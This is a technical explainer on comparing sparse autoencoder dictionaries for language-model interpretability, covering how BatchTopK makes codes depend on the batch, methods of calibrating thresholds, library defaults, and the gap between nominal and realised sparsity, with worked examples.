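# Comparing Sparse Autoencoder Dictionaries on Downstream Tasks: Batch Dependence, Realised Sparsity and Compute Budgets

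## Sparse autoencoder dictionaries and how they are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It expresses each signal as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that many entries will match something a person can recognise, such as legal language or DNA sequences. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. There are several SAE designs, and developers often argue for a new one by citing a higher score on a task such as classifying text or steering a model's output. The strength of that evidence depends on how each team built its dictionary and ran the test.

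### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector *x* of *d* numbers, called its activations. Researchers often take *x* from the residual stream, a running vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small research model whose residual stream has 512 entries.

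Researchers can easily record all of these numbers at once, and can silence or stimulate any neuron (a unit that supplies one entry of such a vector) and watch what changes. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* contrasts this with neuroscience, where experiments are far harder to run. Interpreting the numbers is harder than recording them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A high value on it could have several unrelated explanations, and suppressing it to stop the model writing Korean might also damage the model's handling of citations.

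The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A space of 512 dimensions holds at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm when few features are present at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it may not be the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues gave a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

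SAEs also rely on the assumption that an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

The SAE learns its directions from data. Their number, *m*, is the width of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. For each input, the encoder computes one number per entry, the pre-activation, and a selection rule σ then sets most of these numbers to zero:

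$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a)$$

The result *z* is the input's code, and each of its *m* coordinates is a latent. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ, the *i*-th column of the decoder matrix, is the dictionary direction for latent *i*. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. Suppose that for some token latent 17 has the value 3.0, latent 2,040 has the value 1.2, and all the others are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding 3.0 times *d*₁₇, 1.2 times *d*₂₀₄₀ and the offset. If latent 17 is active mainly on Arabic text and latent 2,040 mainly inside quotations, the researcher has a readable description of what the model represented at that token. The arithmetic does not guarantee that a latent stands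 for a concept, so somebody still has to check.

The L0 of a code, written ‖z‖₀, is its number of non-zero latents, which is 2 in this example. A sparser code has a lower L0. Papers usually report L0 averaged over many inputs, so a reported L0 of 40 can include some inputs with 10 active latents and others with 90.

Developers train the SAE to make a loss small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, wrote its general form, apart from optional extra terms, as

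$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty *S* on codes that are not sparse, weighted by the sparsity coefficient λ. The two terms conflict, since a lower L0 usually means a worse reconstruction for a given training method and width. Many designs add a term that revives dead latents, which are latents that have stopped activating altogether. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures. A dictionary's stated width can therefore be much larger than the number of latents in use.

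Older dictionary learning methods ran a separate search for the coefficients of each input. An SAE's encoder instead computes them in a single pass through fixed weights, which is called amortised inference. Bricken and colleagues preferred this partly because it scales to very large datasets, and partly because they suspected that a separate search for each input might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

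### How the selection rules set sparsity

Most comparisons in the literature involve four selection rules. TopK and BatchTopK take the target number of active latents as a setting. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the number depends on the penalty, so developers have to tune λ until the L0 reaches the target.

ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero. ReLU SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, as a substitute for L0. L0 is a count, so it does not change when the weights change slightly and gives no gradient for training. But L1 depends on the size of the latents as well as their number, so a latent at 10 adds ten times as much to the penalty as a latent at 1, and training shrinks values that should be large. Training could also halve the penalty, without changing L0 or the reconstruction, by halving every latent and doubling the length of every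 direction. To prevent this, developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

TopK keeps the *k* largest pre-activations of each input. This sets L0 to *k* for easy and hard inputs alike, so TopK needs no sparsity penalty.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the *n* × *k* largest pre-activations across a batch of *n* inputs. Each input uses *k* latents on average, but some use more than others. Because an input's code depends on the other inputs in the batch, Bussmann et al. replaced the rule with a fixed threshold after training.

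JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each latent has its own threshold, learned during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU for latents whose pre-activations are high when a concept is present and slightly positive when it is absent. The threshold removes the small values without shrinking the large ones. Their penalty is λ times L0 itself, which doesn't provide a useful gradient for training the thresholds, so they estimate one from pre-activations near the threshold.

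For an input with pre-activations of 5.0, 2.1, 0.6 and −0.8, ReLU leaves three latents active. TopK with *k* = 2 keeps the two largest, as does JumpReLU with every threshold at 1. Under BatchTopK, the number of active latents depends on the other inputs in the batch.

Tuning λ takes extra compute, because the same λ does not always give the same L0. To get JumpReLU SAEs with about 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. They also pointed out that the JumpReLU evaluation had picked the SAE closest to the desired sparsity from each sweep, and had therefore compared SAEs whose sparsity differed significantly.

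### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

Two scores can be computed without a downstream task. One is reconstruction error, the average squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess.

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when a researcher substitutes the reconstruction for the real activation in mid-computation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, defined it as

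$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where *H*orig is the model's ordinary loss in predicting the next token, *H*\* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and *H*₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If those losses were 3.0, 3.2 and 12.0, the score would be 8.8 / 9.0, or about 98%.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and obtained 98.2% on this measure. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. They preferred to report this compute comparison.

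Gao and colleagues called it unfair to compare the reconstruction error of dictionaries of different widths, because reconstruction is easier with a wider dictionary. An infinitely wide dictionary could store a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured number to guide their work and found none that satisfied them. Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on the usual internal scores are not reliably matched by gains in practical performance, which is the main reason for testing dictionaries on downstream tasks.

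### Prediction tasks and control tasks

Downstream tasks fall into two families. In a prediction task, the researcher reads the code without changing the model. For example, to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the researcher runs each review through the language model, encodes the activations, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the codes. In sparse probing, the probe may use only a few latents. Karvonen and colleagues choose the latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples. The number of latents the probe may use is called the probe size, which is unrelated to the *k* of TopK.

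Details of the protocol determine what such a score can show. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each latent on 61 binary classification datasets and kept the best result. The probes used pre-activations, so the rule that selects active latents did not directly affect the result.

In a control task, the researcher changes something inside the model and observes what it does next, for example to make an assistant answer in Arabic without asking it to. This is called steering, and with an SAE it can mean adding a dictionary direction to the activations or fixing a latent at a chosen value. Bricken and colleagues used one latent for both detection and control. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, which makes it a fair detector. They then held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list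 of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the samples were consistent with their interpretation of the latent.

Scoring control is harder than counting correct labels. In the steering benchmark *AxBench* (2025), a language model rates how strongly the wanted concept appears in a text, from 0 to 2, and is told to ignore grammar and logical coherence for this rating. Other tests check for side effects. RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adopted, edits latents to make a model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

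Success at prediction does not establish success at control, or vice versa. For example, a latent can predict the sentiment of a review even if the model does not use that latent's direction in forming its answer. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) asked for prediction to be tested on held-out data and compared with ordinary supervised probes, and for control to be compared with rival steering methods and checked for effects on other capabilities.

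### A one-point lead

In a hypothetical example, a team trains dictionary A, compares it with an existing dictionary B on identifying complaints among customer emails, and announces that A is better. The team reports only the two accuracies and omits everything else in this table.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Selection during the test | Across the whole batch | Fixed threshold, each email alone |
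| Average active latents (L0) | 58 | 40 |
| Training tokens | 500 million | 100 million |
| Encoding passes per email | 10 | 1 |

Because of how A selects its latents, an email's code and label might depend on which other emails are in the batch. A's 91% score may therefore not hold for emails processed one at a time.

A also has 18 more active latents than B on each email, so its advantage may come from having more latents to work with rather than from learning better directions. If so, B might match A at an L0 of 58. A further question is how the number of active latents affects a sparse probe, which reads only a handful of latents.

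A was also trained on five times as much text. B might catch up with the same training, but "the same" could mean equal tokens or equal arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Dictionaries can also differ in training data and sparsity at once. In evaluations of SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported a loss recovered of 0.945 after 5 million randomly selected tokens and 0.961 after 25 million. The score of one-latent probes fell from 0.708 to 0.697. Because the average L0 also fell, from 352 to 331, it is unclear how much of either change came from the extra data and how much from the difference in sparsity.

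A refines each code over ten passes (iterative inference), while B computes it once. B's directions might do as well with the same refinement. Someone with millions of emails would also have to decide whether a one-point gain justifies ten times the encoding work.

It is also unclear whether A's one-point lead in accuracy is large or small. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two dictionaries whose L0 differed by less than 0.03% and whose reconstruction error differed by about 0.3%. Over 113 labelled tasks, five-latent probes on the two differed by about 0.004 in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one), with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.007. AUROC and accuracy are different scales, but the result gives some idea of how small the differences between well-matched dictionaries can be. Other open questions are whether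 A would still lead after a second training run from a different random start, or on a different set of emails, and whether an ordinary probe on the raw activations would beat both dictionaries. If the team's aim is to make an assistant handle complaints more politely, a test of recognising complaints may not bear on the choice between A and B.

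## Why an input's code can depend on the rest of its batch

Researchers usually encode activations in batches because a graphics processor handles many inputs faster together than one at a time. For most SAEs, the grouping does not affect the codes, but under BatchTopK it can change them. A fixed threshold removes this dependence, although there are several ways to choose the threshold and they can give different codes.

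For a language model, an input is normally the activation at one token. A batch may contain tokens from hundreds of documents or from just one.

### What each rule compares

Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the pre-activation of latent *j* on input *i*. ReLU and JumpReLU treat each pre-activation separately:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij} & \text{if } a_{ij} > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For ReLU, every θⱼ is zero. TopK compares the latents of one input with each other, so a latent can be set to zero because another latent on the same input is larger. In all three cases, an input's code does not depend on the pre-activations of other inputs.

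For BatchTopK, let τ(*X*) be the smallest of the *n* × *k* pre-activations kept in a batch *X* of *n* inputs. Then, ignoring ties,

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij} & \text{if } a_{ij} \geq \tau(X) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is also a threshold rule, but the threshold comes from the batch. The other inputs affect input *i* only through this threshold, τ(*X*). Raising it removes the input's weakest active latents, and lowering it adds the strongest inactive ones. The batch cannot reorder an input's latents or change the value of a latent that stays active. Latents far above the usual range of thresholds therefore usually stay active, while those near the threshold can be active in one batch and inactive in another.

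The inputs compete because they share a limit of *n* × *k* active latents. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the constraints for each design. For TopK, the sum of (‖*z*ᵢ‖₀ − *k*)² over all inputs must be zero, so every input has exactly *k* active latents. For BatchTopK, only the average of ‖*z*ᵢ‖₀ − *k* must be zero, so if one input goes over *k*, others must go under it. ReLU and JumpReLU have no constraint of this kind. The paper's analysis replaces the constraint with a penalty of fixed weight, under which the inputs no longer affect one another. They don't affect one another under a fixed threshold either. Exact batch selection in effect sets a new penalty weight for every batch.

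BatchTopK compares raw values, which favours inputs with large activations. At layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured an average activation length of 133 with a standard deviation of 225, which suggests a few very long vectors. Unless the developer rescales each input separately, such vectors can take up much of the allowance. Stevens's guide, *Training SAEs*, recommends scaling the data so that the average length is √*d*. This makes *k* more comparable between models, but a single scale factor for the whole dataset does not remove the differences between inputs.

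### A worked example

Take a dictionary with three latents, *k* = 1 and batches of two inputs, so that each batch keeps its two largest pre-activations. There are four inputs:

- A has pre-activations (5, 3, 1).
- B has pre-activations (4, 2, 0).
- C has pre-activations (1, 0.5, 0).
- D has pre-activations (9, 7, 6).

Pairing A with each of the others gives three different codes for A.

| Batch | Values kept | Smallest value kept | Active latents |
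|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 from A, 4 from B | 4 | A has 1, B has 1 |
| A and C | 5 and 3 from A | 3 | A has 2, C has 0 |
| A and D | 9 and 7 from D | 7 | A has 0, D has 2 |

Beside D, A has an empty code, so the decoder reconstructs A from the offset alone, even though A's activation is the same in all three rows. Scale also affects how many latents each input keeps. If A's pre-activations were twice as large, at (10, 6, 2), A would keep two latents beside B, and B would keep none. TopK would keep the same latent of A at either scale.

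Encoding A by itself does not solve the problem, because with one input in the batch, the rule keeps that input's *k* largest pre-activations, which is TopK. A then has one active latent, but so does C, whose largest pre-activation is only 1. A BatchTopK dictionary run this way can no longer vary the number of active latents between inputs, as it could in training.

The rule exists to allow that flexibility. D has three strong pre-activations and C has none, so giving both the same number of latents would be wasteful. Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Beginning-of-text tokens, which carry little information, were at the low end.

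For use after training, Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest positive value kept in each of a number of batches and average them:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{\,z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\,\}\big]$$

The three batches in the table give θ = (4 + 3 + 7) / 3, or about 4.67. With this threshold, each input's code is the same whatever else is in the batch. A has one active latent, B and C have none, and D has three. The average is still one per input, although on real data the L0 under a fixed threshold can differ from *k*. Barez and colleagues describe this procedure as JumpReLU with a single global threshold.

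Some of these codes differ from the ones that batch selection produced. B has lost the latent that was active when it was batched with A, and D has gained a third active latent. The threshold also depends on which batches the developer used to calculate it. If the developer had used the other three possible pairs (B with C, B with D, and C with D), the smallest kept values would have been 2, 7 and 7. The threshold would then be their average, 5.33, and A would have no active latents. But once the threshold is set, it is the same for every test input, so A's code no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

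### Where the cutoff settles in large batches

Batches in practice are much larger than two tokens. Bussmann and colleagues trained with 4,096 tokens per batch, so at *k* = 32 the tokens shared an allowance of 131,072 active latents. A token with 80 active latents uses 48 more than its equal share. Those 48 are only 0.04% of the allowance, but they would be 19% of the allowance for a batch of eight tokens.

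More generally, let *N*(*t*) be the number of latents whose pre-activations exceed *t* on a randomly chosen input. This number falls as *t* rises. The batch cutoff is roughly the value of *t* at which the average of *N*(*t*) over the batch equals *k*. In a large batch of independent inputs, that average is close to the average over the whole population, so the cutoff settles near the value *t*\* that satisfies

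$$\mathbb{E}[N(t^{*})] = k$$

A fraction *k*/*m* of all pre-activations lies above *t*\*, so *t*\* is a quantile. With 12,288 latents and *k* = 32, one of the settings that Bussmann and colleagues used, 0.26% of pre-activations exceed it.

How far the cutoff swings around *t*\* depends on the batch size. For independent inputs, its standard deviation is approximately

$$\mathrm{sd}(\tau) \approx \frac{s}{r\sqrt{n}}$$

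where *s* is the standard deviation of *N*(*t*\*) across inputs and *r* is the rate at which the average of *N*(*t*) falls as *t* rises past *t*\*. A cutoff from 64 tokens swings about eight times as much as one from 4,096. It also swings more when inputs differ greatly in how many latents they need, which is the situation BatchTopK was designed for.

Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have similar numbers of strong pre-activations. If one sentence of a legal contract has many, the next probably does too. For a batch made of separate sequences of length *L*, a correlation of ρ between the counts of any two tokens in the same sequence makes the variance of the cutoff 1 + (*L* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tokens were independent.

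In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries on about 2,048 shuffled tokens per step. Their new design carries each latent's value forward from one token to the next, so it needed unbroken text. They trained it on 256-token sequences, with about eight in a batch of the same size. If ρ were 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cutoff from those eight sequences would be about as steady as one from 77 independent tokens. Luo and colleagues matched the number of tokens per step and in total, but the cutoffs may still have been noisier for the new design.

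Making a batch larger does not remove the dependence on the batch if all its text is of one kind, because the cutoff approaches the quantile for that kind of text. A batch of computer code and a batch of chat messages can therefore have different cutoffs, however large they are. An English comment in a program could then have different active latents from the same words in a chat, even if the language model's activations were identical.

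### Ways to choose the threshold

Averaging the smallest kept values, as Bussmann and colleagues do, requires only some extra batches after training. The result depends on the size of those batches as well as their content, because the average cutoff of many small batches can differ from the cutoff of one large batch.

Many developers instead keep a running estimate during training. After each batch they move the threshold a small step towards the newest smallest kept value:

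$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\,\theta + (1 - \beta)\,\tau(X)$$

With β = 0.9 the estimate reflects roughly the last ten batches, and with β = 0.999 roughly the last thousand. Averaging over few batches makes the threshold noisy, but averaging over many can leave it out of date, since the encoder's weights, and therefore its pre-activations, change throughout training. Luo and colleagues used 0.999, beginning at step 1,000 of 244,140. The thresholded rule gives the same codes as batch selection only when no pre-activation lies between the threshold and the batch's cutoff, although Luo and colleagues call the two equivalent.

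The estimate's starting value also matters, mainly in short training runs. In Stevens's published code, the estimate starts at zero. With a weight of 0.001 on each new batch, it would reach only 63% of its eventual value after 1,000 batches, and a threshold that is too low lets in too many latents. After 5,000 batches, it would be above 99%.

A third method is to calculate the quantile directly. The developer collects pre-activations on a large sample and sets the threshold so that an average of *k* per input exceed it. This targets the L0 itself and removes the noise from small batches. The model card for *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, a dictionary of 4,096 latents with *k* = 32 for a model of brain scans, describes a threshold fixed using the whole training matrix of 499,000 tokens. If its developers applied the usual selection rule to the whole matrix as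 one batch, the threshold is the value that 0.78% of pre-activations exceed. They stored the threshold in the file because new data, batched differently, would otherwise not reproduce the activations from training.

A single threshold can match the average number of active latents and still change how often a particular latent is active. Levinson therefore calibrated a separate threshold for each latent. The study tested a training method meant to make latents represent more specific concepts, partly by measuring how often pairs of latents were active on the same token. The dictionary had 20,480 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. Levinson planned to count these co-occurrences over 35 million tokens, but the counts weren't reproducible with batch selection because whether a latent was active on a token depended on the rest of the batch.

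To solve this, Levinson ran 5 million tokens through the dictionary and set each latent's threshold so that the latent was active as often as it had been under batch selection. The threshold then wrongly adds the latent on as many tokens as it wrongly omits it, so Levinson calls this an equal-error-rate procedure. Levinson then kept the thresholds fixed for the full count.

The differences Levinson wanted to detect were small. The new training method lowered the average strength of association between latents by 7.5%, or 0.00017 on a scale where 1 is perfect association. Batch selection could have distorted this measure as well as making it noisy. Lowering the cutoff admits many latents at once and raising it removes many, so two unrelated latents can appear associated because they share a changing cutoff.

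Setting a separate threshold for each latent takes more data than setting a single shared one. An average latent in Levinson's dictionary was active on about 0.3% of tokens, or about 15,600 times in the calibration sample, which is enough to estimate its threshold well. A latent active on one token in a million would appear only about five times, too few for a reliable estimate.

The methods can give different results even on the four inputs above. The next table uses the three batches that contain A, which pair it with B, C and D in that order. The running estimates give each new batch a weight of 0.1.

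| Method | Threshold | Active latents in A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Average of smallest kept values | 4.67 | 1, 0, 0, 3 |
| Running estimate, starting at zero | 1.29 | 2, 2, 0, 3 |
| Running estimate, starting at the first batch's value | 4.21 | 1, 0, 0, 3 |
| Quantile matched to *k* | Any value between 4 and 5 | 1, 0, 0, 3 |
| One threshold per latent, matched to its frequency | Different for each latent | 1, 0, 0, 2 |

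D loses its third latent in the last row because that latent was never active in any of the three batches, so its own threshold has to be at least 6. If the order of the batches is reversed, the running estimate that starts at the first batch's value becomes 6.34, which leaves A with no active latents and D with two. Three batches are far too few for a real calibration. With thousands of large, well-mixed batches, the single-threshold methods should produce similar thresholds, but separate thresholds for each latent can still differ from these however much data the developer uses.

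Unlike JumpReLU's thresholds, none of these is learned by minimising the SAE's loss. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that BatchTopK's threshold fell as L0 increased while JumpReLU's rose, and suggested that JumpReLU works better at a high L0 because each latent's threshold can adjust.

### What the software does during evaluation

Most of the widely used software switches to a threshold by default, though at different points. SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs, switches when the user saves the dictionary. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library saves BatchTopK dictionaries as JumpReLU ones so that they work consistently at any batch size. It does the same for Matryoshka dictionaries trained with BatchTopK. (A Matryoshka SAE can rebuild the input from the first part of its dictionary as well as from the whole.) Codes computed with the saved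 dictionary therefore do not depend on the batch.

When the user puts a model from the Overcomplete library into evaluation mode, it ignores its top-k setting and applies a running threshold, with a default momentum of 0.9, according to the Kempner Institute's documentation page, *Batch TopK SAE*. Unusually, Overcomplete's top-k setting is the total number of active latents allowed across the batch, whereas in SAELens it is the average per input. In Overcomplete, a value of 50 with a batch of 1,024 inputs leaves about one active latent for every 20 inputs. To get 32 per input in a batch of 4,096, the user would have to enter 131,072. Two teams that report the same *k* from different libraries may therefore have specified very different dictionaries.

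It is easy to forget to switch on evaluation mode. In Stevens's code, a model still in training mode selects across the batch and updates its stored threshold whenever it encodes an input, so a researcher who tests in that mode alters the dictionary with the test data. In evaluation mode, if the stored threshold is still zero because the module was never trained, the code falls back on ReLU and keeps every positive pre-activation, so hundreds or thousands of latents could be active when the developer expected 32.

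Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEBench's dictionaries with the dictionary_learning library, whose encoders can support both top-k selection and a threshold, so knowing the library is not enough to tell which rule produced a given score. Pach, Karthik and colleagues released a copy of the library with their code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. In that copy, the ordinary TopK encoder has a threshold option that is off by default, although the training code keeps a running threshold. Leaving the option off is harmless for ordinary TopK, which does not depend on the batch. The choice would matter for a BatchTopK dictionary, so anyone who cites a SAEBench score for one should check the encoder behind it.

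Batch dependence can return even after a developer sets a fixed threshold. The same copy's evaluation functions have an option, also off by default, that divides the activations by the average length of the vectors in the batch. Suppose A's largest pre-activation is 5 and the threshold is 4.67. If A shares a batch with longer vectors and the rescaling lowers its pre-activations by 10%, the 5 becomes 4.5 and the latent switches off. The rescaling would affect a JumpReLU dictionary just as much. The BrainLM dictionary avoids the problem by storing a fixed mean and scale alongside its threshold.

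There is very little evidence on how much the choice of rule changes a score. In an early, informal test on GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK's developers found that the fixed threshold performed slightly better than batch selection, which they attributed to the batch cutoff being a noisier version of the same threshold. The test used a single set of training runs and measured reconstruction error and the effect on the language model's predictions. They also found that BatchTopK selection performed badly on a dictionary trained with TopK, as did TopK selection on a dictionary trained with BatchTopK, so changing the rule after training can hurt performance.

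No published study appears to have measured the gap for sparse probing or steering. The early result suggests that the gap is small for large, mixed batches, and the analysis above gives reason to expect a larger one for small batches or batches of similar text. Measuring it would take little compute, because a team could save the language model's activations once, encode them with both rules, and run the same probe on both sets of codes.

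### What batch selection does to a downstream test

Most obviously, a score can change with the batch size or the order of the test set. Suppose A is an email and its second latent, with a pre-activation of 3, indicates a complaint. A one-latent probe on this latent detects the complaint when A is in a batch with C and misses it when A is in a batch with B or D. Shuffling the test set would change the accuracy even though the dictionary and the emails stayed the same. If dictionary X leads dictionary Y by one point, the team would need to know how much shuffling the data changes the score.

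The order of the examples can also create a false signal, because many datasets list all the positive examples before the negative ones. For example, a latent might have a pre-activation of 5 on every email, which gives no information about whether the email is a complaint. If complaints have stronger pre-activations on other latents, batches of complaints might have a cutoff of 6 and batches of other emails a cutoff of 4. The latent would then be inactive on every complaint and active on every other email. A method that chooses latents by the difference in their average values would select it, and the probe would classify the sorted test set perfectly, but the latent would be useless in mixed batches. A dictionary with a fixed threshold could not gain this advantage, so the comparison would favour batch selection even if its directions were no better.

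Even when the data are shuffled, test inputs in the same batch still influence one another. Researchers usually calculate the uncertainty in a score as if test examples were independent. If one unusual input raises the cutoff for its whole batch, it may cause several errors together, and the usual confidence interval will be too narrow. A team that trains its probe on codes from batches of 4,096 and then applies it to batches of eight has a related problem, because the probe was trained on codes with a steady cutoff and is now applied to codes with a variable one.

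Other uses of a dictionary need the code of a single text to be reproducible. Under batch selection, a researcher may report that a latent was active on a certain sentence, and a colleague who encodes only that sentence may find it inactive. Processing one document at a time does not prevent this, because the document's tokens still compete with each other, so adding a paragraph at the end can change which latents are active at the beginning. This is particularly odd for models such as GPT-2, where a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, but its code can also depend on later tokens.

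The same problem affects steering and monitoring during generation. The software may process a 500-token prompt in one batch and then generate the answer one token at a time. With batch selection, the prompt's tokens share an allowance of 500 × *k* active latents, while each new token gets exactly *k*, as under TopK. An analyst who later encodes the finished conversation in one batch will get different codes from those the monitor used.

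The batch size used to train a benchmark's classifier can also affect the benchmark's scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) varied this batch size in a SAEBench test of whether editing a few latents can remove a misleading cue from a classifier. Across 39 SAEs, the scores agreed best with a ground-truth measure at the default of 16 and substantially worse at 64. This effect would occur even if every input's code were fixed, so a team that changes "the batch size" needs to specify whether it means the classifier's or the SAE's.

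### Rounding differences in the language model

Even with a fixed threshold, an input's code can change with batch size, because the language model's activations can vary slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors often divide the work differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order. These small differences carry through the remaining layers, and the SAE's encoder can add more.

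These differences matter most in low-precision formats. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. A pre-activation very close to a threshold of 4.67 may therefore fall above it in one run and below it in another. With JumpReLU, or with BatchTopK after calibration, this switches the latent between zero and about 4.67. TopK has a similar problem when two pre-activations are nearly tied for the last place. ReLU is less sensitive because its threshold is zero, so a latent that crosses it changes only between zero and a very small value.

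Rounding can change a code only where a pre-activation is almost exactly at the cutoff. Batch selection can move the cutoff by much more. In the worked example, the cutoff ranged from 3 to 7. To separate the two effects, a researcher can save the activations from one run of the language model and encode them in batches of different sizes. Any large change in the codes must come from the SAE or from how the software scales the SAE's inputs. Running the language model again at another batch size, with the SAE's threshold and scaling fixed, shows how much rounding changes the codes.

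## Nominal and realised sparsity in trained dictionaries

A fixed threshold gives each input a single code, but it doesn't determine how many latents will be active. A dictionary's nominal sparsity is *k*, the number of active latents its developer specifies in training. Its realised sparsity is the L0 measured on actual data with the selection rule used in the test. The two can differ in four ways: the average L0 can be higher or lower than *k*, individual inputs can be far from the average, the average can change on new kinds of data, and a few special tokens can distort it.

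### Averages that miss the target

Only TopK is certain to hit its target on every input.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured how far each method's realised sparsity was from its target. They trained dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They counted active latents on ImageNet validation images and on 20 million tokens of FineWeb, a corpus of web text. The table gives the lowest and highest average counts across the 12 combinations of model and width. Their own method, ConSDL, finds each code by repeated optimisation under a sparsity penalty.

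| Method | Target 32 | Target 64 | Target 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| BatchTopK | 32 | 64 | 128–129 |
| ReLU | 29–34 | 54–68 | 113–134 |
| ConSDL | 32–37 | 57–75 | 110–138 |

ReLU and ConSDL miss their nominal sparsity because a penalty raises the loss when latents are active but does not fix how many are active. Roughly, a latent stays active on an input if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. How many latents meet that condition depends on the model, the width and the random initialisation. In the SAEs with 6,144 latents, an L1 coefficient of 0.00012 produced an L0 of 33 on GPT-2 Small, 34 on Pythia-160M, 54 on DINOv2 and 65 on CLIP.

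The L0 is also sensitive to small changes in the coefficient. On CLIP, raising the coefficient by a quarter, to 0.00015, cut the L0 from 65 to 34. Near those values, a 1% change in the coefficient would move the L0 by about 3%. Even with a well-chosen coefficient, the L0 varies between runs. The CLIP average of 65 had a standard deviation of 3.2 across three random starts.

A coarse search over sparsity penalties can miss a target L0 by a wide margin. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, trained ReLU SAEs on activations from an image model with penalties of 0.1 and 0.01, and got average L0s of 6.75 and 150.69 on held-out data. Their BatchTopK SAEs, with k set to 16 and 32, averaged 16.04 and 32.12. The ReLU SAE with the 0.01 penalty had a lower normalised reconstruction error than the BatchTopK SAE with k = 32 (0.22 against 0.26), but it used nearly five times as many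 latents, so these figures don't show which design reconstructs better at equal sparsity.

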